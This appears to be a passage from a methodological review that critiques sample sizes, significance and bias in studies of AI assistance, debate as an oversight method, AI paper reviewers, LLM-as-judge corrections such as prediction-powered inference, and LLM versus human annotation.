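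These results are based on four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had scored far higher than the others without help (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). They explain that the experiment required participants who lacked some knowledge or skill the assistant could provide. Excluding people based on their unaided scores is less worrying than excluding them based on how much the assistant helped them. The exclusion also cannot explain the largest gain, because if the fifth person had gained nothing, the average gain would have fallen only from 36 points to 29.

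In a t-test across four people, an average gain of 36 points would be significant if the standard deviation of their individual gains were below about 23 points. The 10-point lead over the assistant would be significant only if the standard deviation of the four people's scores were below about 6 points.

The choice of questions adds uncertainty to this smaller gap, because the assistant was scored on the full question sets and the participants on samples of 100. If participants were right 75% of the time, the 95% interval from question sampling alone would extend 4 to 9 points on either side of their average, depending on how often they got the same questions right. There is therefore strong evidence that the assistant helped people a great deal, but weaker evidence that people improved on the assistant.

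The paper calls the experiment a proof of concept, and its small size is reasonable for that purpose. Cost is a less convincing reason for using so few people, since they were not rare experts. Asking fifty people ten questions each would have been a better use of the same number of answers, and the extra cost would have been mostly for recruitment and training. The result extends to similar questions and, with some caution, to other people without specialist knowledge. The assistant dates from 2022 and is long out of date.

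### Debates with the same judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people can learn from advisers who may be deliberately misleading them. Judges chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, without seeing the story it was about. In a debate, one person argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one, and both could quote short passages from the story. In a "consultancy", the judge heard from only one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

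Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a significant difference in a two-proportion test (p = 0.04). Both are well above the 50% expected from guessing. The earlier finding that people can benefit from an unreliable adviser thus also held under harsher conditions, although the two studies' percentages are not comparable because the tasks differed.

The same 19 people served as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from a university debate team, one was a master's student, and six belonged to the research team. Participants could not see who else was in a session until it was over. Judges saw the debaters' speeches only after both had finished writing, so that timing would not reveal the dishonest debater, who often took longer. But judges knew whether they were in a debate or a consultancy, and the six team members presumably also knew what the study hoped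 to find. This knowledge could not affect the scoring, which used an answer key, but it could have affected how hard people tried.

A p-value of 0.04 for a gap of 10 points implies a standard error of about 4.9 points and a 95% interval from just above zero to about 20 points. The minimum detectable effect is about 14 points. If debate truly improves accuracy by 10 points, a study of this size would find a significant difference only slightly more than half the time.

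The test also treats every session as independent, although each judge decided many questions. Some judges may be better at following a debate than at questioning a consultant, and others the reverse. If such differences increased the variance by 10%, the p-value would rise above 0.05. With ten sessions of each kind per judge, a correlation of just over 0.01 between a judge's sessions of the same kind would be enough. Differences in judges' general ability largely cancel if the same people judge both kinds of session.

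The timing of the sessions is a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers developed the consultancy condition only in June. Judges learned the right answer after each session, so they may have been more skilled by the time they judged consultancies. The people who argued for wrong answers were also more practised by then, which would have made consultancies harder to judge. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not perfectly controlled. Randomly assigning sessions to the two formats over the same period would have prevented this problem.

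Sessions averaged about 1,000 words and the debaters had to know a long story, so there were good reasons to keep the study small. But a 10-point gap is not a large effect for this sample. The evidence supports the paper's description of debate as "a promising approach", but a single borderline result from 19 people is too weak to demonstrate that debate helps judges find the truth, as the paper claims. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the study found no difference between debate and consultancy. The authors suggest that GPT-4 may not have been skilled enough at arguing and deceiving. The human result applies most clearly to practised debaters who argue about fiction.

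### Many experts with a few papers each

A study can recruit many raters even when they are expensive experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked whether AI systems can review scientific papers as well as people do. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. A scientist in the relevant field judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was, and whether it gave enough evidence. A second scientist rated the criticisms for 27 of the papers, so only one scientist rated most of the criticisms.

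The main outcome was the share of a reviewer's criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best human reviewer of each paper, and these reviewers averaged 48.2% on this measure. The comparisons used paired t-tests, with the paper as the unit of analysis.

| AI reviewer | Average share | Difference from the top human reviewer, in percentage points | 95% interval | p-value |
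|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | +11.6 | 3.0 to 20.3 | 0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | +4.9 | −3.2 to 13.0 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | +2.0 | −6.7 to 10.6 | 0.65 |

The minimum detectable effect is about 12 points. Kim and colleagues describe Claude and Gemini as statistically indistinguishable from the top human reviewer, but both intervals include a clear advantage for either side. The result for GPT-5.2 is stronger because it remains significant after a Holm correction for all ten comparisons between the five groups of reviewers. The scientists rated only about two papers each, so dependence between papers rated by the same person matters little. Even a correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the standard error by less than a tenth.

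The mixed-effects model that the study uses to check its test is less reliable than the test itself. The model includes a random intercept for each paper but no random effect for scientists, and it does not let the gap between reviewers vary from paper to paper. Simulations by Barr and colleagues showed that leaving out this kind of variation can produce many false positives.

GPT-5.2 did worse than the top human reviewer on correctness, with p = 0.046 in the paired test and p < 0.001 in the mixed model. Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller p-value to greater statistical power, but at least part of the difference probably comes from treating criticisms of the same paper as independent evidence about the gap. The mixed model also covers only the three separate criteria, so it does not check the main result of 60.0% against 48.2%.

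Rater disagreement also weakens the correctness result. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed about its correctness 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28 because they called most criticisms correct. They often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and the top human reviewers depends on those judgments.

The ratings were not blinded, and recruiting more scientists would not have fixed that. The rating sheet identified the AI reviewers as AI, and their criticisms had headings and quoted evidence, while the human reviewers' criticisms were plain paragraphs. In most of the labelling experiments described earlier, an AI label lowered ratings. If it did so here, GPT-5.2's measured lead is too small. The headings and quoted evidence may have had the opposite effect, raising the AI reviewers' ratings.

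The outcome measure also favours short reviews. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and were told to include only significant ones, while human reviewers often listed minor points too. The limit of five makes a high share of good criticisms easier to achieve, although Kim and colleagues see it as a stricter standard for AI. In total, the top human reviewers received about twice as many fully positive ratings as GPT-5.2 (544 against 259). GPT-5.2's typical criticism was better, but the best human reviewer would have given an author more good criticisms.

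The result extends to scientists in similar fields and to published papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. It may not hold for weaker submissions that journals reject.

### Checking an automated judge on 164 pairs

In the same study, the researchers also measured how often different reviewers make the same criticism. This required comparing 65,704 pairs of criticisms, too many for people to do, so they used GPT-5.4 as a judge. They checked it against 164 pairs they had labelled by hand, but did not state how many people labelled them. GPT-5.4 matched 92.7% of the labels (95% Wilson interval 87.6% to 95.8%).

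That interval is reasonably narrow, but the two kinds of error matter separately, and each is estimated from a smaller sample. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 pairs that made the same criticism, or 87%, with a Wilson interval from 77% to 93%. It wrongly matched 3 of the 94 pairs that made different criticisms, a false-positive rate of 3.2% with an interval from about 1% to 9%.

GPT-5.4 compared pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers of the same paper and judged 6.0% of the pairs to be the same criticism. Its false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%, so most of these matches could be real or all of them could be mistakes. After correcting for GPT-5.4's errors, Kim and colleagues estimate the true share at 3.4%, with an interval from 0% to 7.7%. The corrected share would be 5.7% if GPT-5.4 had made one false match in the hand-labelled sample instead of three, and zero if it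 had made six.

The hand-labelled pairs also differed from typical pairs of human criticisms. None came from two human reviewers, and 27 of the 94 non-matching pairs concerned the same part of a paper, which makes them easier to confuse. Among pairs from two human reviewers, only about 8% make different criticisms of the same part. The judge's false-positive rate on pairs from two human reviewers may therefore be lower than 3.2%, in which case the corrected figure understates how much human reviewers overlap.

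For two different AI reviewers, the corrected share is 20.9%, with an interval from 16.2% to 25.4%. Even the low end of this interval is above the high end of the interval for human reviewers, so AI reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do. The paper estimates that they do so roughly six times as often, but that ratio is much less certain because the human share it divides by could be close to zero.

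## Adding language-model judges to a small human sample

In the study of AI reviewers, researchers checked an LLM judge by hand on 164 pairs of criticisms, then used it to compare tens of thousands. The study corrected for the judge's errors. Using a judge this way is common, but researchers usually omit the correction. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the usual procedure. Experts rate a convenience sample, and researchers measure how well an LLM judge agrees with them. If agreement passes a threshold, the judge rates everything else, and the researchers base their conclusion on the judge's ratings alone.

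One problem is that agreement depends on the question. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. A more serious problem is that agreement on individual outputs is weak evidence of whether the judge favours one of the systems.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Suppose the researchers in the candour study have 2,000 prompts. An LLM judge scores both models' replies to all of them, and the three raters score both replies to 100 prompts drawn at random. The judge scores B higher by 0.08 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts. The standard error is 0.0056, so the 95% interval runs from 0.069 to 0.091.

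On the 100 shared prompts, the raters put B ahead by 0.05 and the judge puts it ahead by 0.09. The judge seems to overstate B's lead by 0.04, perhaps because B writes longer replies. The narrow interval does not account for this error, because it only describes how precisely 2,000 prompts measure the judge's average. If the human-minus-judge difference has a standard deviation of 0.16 across the shared prompts, its average has a standard error of 0.016, and the true overstatement could be from about 0.01 to 0.07. Another 20,000 judge ratings would not narrow that range, because only the shared prompts show how far the judge is from the raters.

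### Correcting the judge with the human ratings

The researchers can keep both sets of ratings and subtract the estimated error:

corrected gap = judge's mean over all N prompts + mean of (human − judge) over the n shared prompts

Here this gives 0.08 + (0.05 − 0.09) = 0.04. If the shared prompts are a random sample of all the prompts, then, writing v for variance as before:

variance = v(human)/N + v(human − judge) × (1/n − 1/N)

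The first term is the variance the study would have if the raters had scored all N prompts. The second is the variance added because they scored only n. In the example, the sum is 0.0625/2,000 + 0.0256 × (1/100 − 1/2,000), or about 0.00027, which gives a standard error of 0.017. The interval runs from 0.008 to 0.072, about a third narrower than the interval of 0.001 to 0.099 from the 100 human-rated prompts alone.

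This method is called prediction-powered inference. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, traces it to a 2023 paper in *Science* and describes a refinement that multiplies the judge's ratings by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 0 if the judge adds nothing. With the best weight, the n human ratings are worth as much as this many human ratings without a judge:

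effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and judge ratings or, in this example, between their gaps for each prompt. The table applies both versions to the candour study, assuming that the judge's gaps vary as much across prompts as the raters' do.

| Standard deviation of human − judge | Correlation | Standard error, plain correction | Equivalent human-rated prompts, plain correction | With the best weight |
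|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.011 | 500 | 510 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.017 | 230 | 250 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.020 | 150 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 100 | 130 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.030 | 70 | 110 |

The gain from adding a judge depends on how much its errors vary across prompts, not on their average size. If a judge overstated B's lead by exactly 0.30 on every prompt, the correction would remove the whole error, and the judge would be very useful. A judge that is right on average but erratic adds almost nothing, and without the weight it can make the estimate worse than one based on the human ratings alone.

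Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not to use a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. In simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made the human sample about as informative as one 1.5 times its size. With 30 human ratings and 300 judge ratings, that is a gain of only about 17 human ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated items per condition and sets 15 as the minimum, because the correction can perform poorly with very few.

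The correction also requires researchers to choose the human-rated items at random and to finalize the judge's instructions using other items. If they rewrite the instructions until the judge matches the raters on the 100 shared prompts, the judge's errors will be smaller on those prompts than on the other 1,900.

### How many human ratings a study still needs

Kim derives nearly the same correction from missing-data statistics. In Kim's two-stage design, the judge rates every item, then people rate a subsample that includes each item with known probability π. A model predicts the human rating of every item from the judge's rating. For items that people rated, the estimator adds the prediction error divided by π to the prediction. It then averages over all N items.

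Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it works if either the prediction model or the assumed probabilities are correct. The researchers set the probabilities themselves, so the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts badly, though it will be less precise.

Kim's variance formula also gives the number of human ratings a study needs when it uses a judge. The table shows the number needed to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone. R² is the estimated squared correlation between the predicted and actual human ratings.

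| R² | 400 judge ratings | 2,000 judge ratings | Unlimited judge ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The last column is 200 × (1 − R²), the minimum however many judge ratings are added. Kim also suggests assigning more human ratings to the kinds of items the judge predicts poorly. In the examples, this saved up to 13% of the human ratings when R² was 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but only about 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

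Researchers usually have to estimate R² from a pilot, and the estimate may be far off. If 30 items rated by both humans and the judge give a correlation of 0.80, the 95% interval for R² runs from about 0.38 to 0.81. With 2,000 judge ratings, the required number of human ratings could be from about 40 to 130. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value of R².

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They found even smaller savings in their experiments. An R² of 0.7 is therefore probably optimistic for an older judge that rates a newer, better model.

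Both corrections estimate how the same people would have rated the remaining items, but neither adds any raters. Kim leaves the case of several raters to future work. Under the variances assumed earlier for the candour study, even a judge that perfectly predicted the three raters' scores on all 2,000 prompts would only reduce the standard error for a conclusion about people in general from 0.049 to 0.041. Dividing the 100 human-rated prompts among more people would reduce it much more.

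### High agreement and false findings

Arawjo simulated studies in which the conditions did not differ but the judge was biased, and applied ordinary tests to the uncorrected judge ratings. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when human-judge agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 (on measures such as weighted kappa), which many researchers would call almost perfect. For yes/no labels, higher kappas reduced the risk, but in one scenario the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

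This is probably because an erratic judge's noise hides its bias. A judge's consistency improves its agreement with people, but also makes the false difference from its bias easier to detect. The exact rates depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate. Judges without a bias between conditions had the normal 5% false-positive rate at every level of agreement.

Arawjo found the same problem in real data, using 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models from different providers also scored the essays, and their average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The judges' average scores did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges scored essays on one topic too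 high. After correction, the p-value was 0.31.

Arawjo then repeated the analysis with 300 different samples of human-rated essays. The corrected analysis and an analysis of the human ratings alone each produced a publishable false finding in 3.7% of the samples. The advantage of adding the judges would be in detecting real differences, which this example could not test.

Liu and colleagues got opposite significant results from two LLM judges, OLMo and Qwen, on the same medical answers. They warn that a significant result from one judge may not hold with another. The average kappa between their three judges was 0.118, though all three were small open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and current models may well agree more. They recommend using several judges and reporting their agreement. This can expose a result that depends on the choice of judge, but it can miss a bias that the judges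 share. In Arawjo's example, six judges shared enough of a bias to produce a false finding together.

### Language models, crowd workers and coders

All of these corrections treat the human rating as the right answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question this assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes/no classification task, such as whether a text concerns gun control, from each of 14 political science papers. Thirteen language models and three human coders labelled 100 texts per paper. In addition, 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one paper, half from those on which the models agreed most and half from those on which they agreed least.

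On those 20 texts, the mean Krippendorff's alpha with the three coders was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.03 to 0.23, and the models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. On the full samples, most models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another.

This is good evidence for preferring a recent model to an average crowd worker on such tasks, but weaker evidence for replacing well-trained raters. The coders were the paper's three authors, all PhD students in political science, and they had no training or practice on the individual tasks. In half of the papers their own alpha averaged only 0.28, which is easy to match. The models could also match the coders' alpha and still be more biased, because the coders' errors might be scattered while the models' errors all favour the same side.

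Nakamura and colleagues make a more convincing case about ambiguity. They gave some of the same texts to subject specialists, who agreed with one another 93% of the time where the models agreed and 60% where the models disagreed. After the researchers clarified the instructions for one task, the coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had written the new rules and had already seen the texts, but agreement also rose among crowd workers, who had done neither.

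Researchers can therefore use disagreement between models to find which instructions to improve. But if people rate only the disputed items, the plain correction no longer works, because those items are not a random sample. Researchers can instead give disputed items a higher chance of selection and use Kim's estimator, provided every item has a known chance of being selected.

When some texts remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing a label on each one. If 300 of 1,000 replies are clearly candid and another 100 could reasonably be labelled either way, the share of candid replies is between 30% and 40%. This range reflects the ambiguity but may be too wide to separate two similar models.

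### Deciding between conflicting repetitions

Researchers have also used language models to decide which of two conflicting human studies to believe. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) took three published evaluations, each with one repetition that confirmed the original and one that contradicted it. They gave the raters' instructions to twelve groups of models. In nearly all comparisons, the models' scores correlated strongly with the original and the confirming repetition but not with the contradicting one. The results for grammaticality were less clear.

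Huidrom and Belz would rely on such a check only if several different models strongly agree with one another and with one of the two human studies, and strongly disagree with the other study.

These correlations can be less informative than they look. In one of the three cases, raters scored meeting summaries by six systems and by people, and the scores from nine groups of models correlated with the original scores at 0.89 to 0.97. Much of that correlation came from the human summaries, which scored far above the rest. Without them, the correlations fall to between about 0.2 and 0.6, although all nine groups picked the same best system as the original raters. The groups were also not independent, since any two shared at least two of their four models.

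In the 2025 ReproNLP exercise, Belz and colleagues applied the method to three studies with conflicting results. The table shows two of them.

| Study | Original | Repetition | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues: definitions with errors, for three systems | 16%, 33%, 67% | 57%, 51%, 54% | 25%, 35%, 85% |
| Gu and colleagues: average ranks of MemSum and NeuSum (lower is better) | 1.38, 1.57 | Dublin: 1.27, 1.33; Bielefeld: 1.49, 1.46 | 1.33, 1.35 |

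For the definitions, the models' judgments clearly support the original ranking. For the summaries, Belz and colleagues interpret them as supporting the original and Dublin results, but the lead of 0.02 is practically a tie, since it would amount to a single pair if each of the 63 pairs had one judgment. The models' judgments did not settle the third study, by Reif and colleagues. They put 10 of 15 pairs of systems in the same order as the original and 9 in the same order as the repetition.

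Belz and colleagues caution that a repetition can be done well and still disagree with the models, because its raters may have been an unusual sample. They nevertheless consider the original study more likely to be right if the models and another repetition all strongly agree with it.

That argument is weaker if the models share a bias with one group of raters. The raters of the scientific definitions could look up facts online. If the original pair mostly relied on how plausible a definition sounded, models that saw only the text might agree with them for the same reason, and the stricter second pair could have been more accurate. There is no evidence that this happened. Adding more models would not rule it out, but a specialist could do so by checking a few dozen of the disputed definitions against reliable sources.
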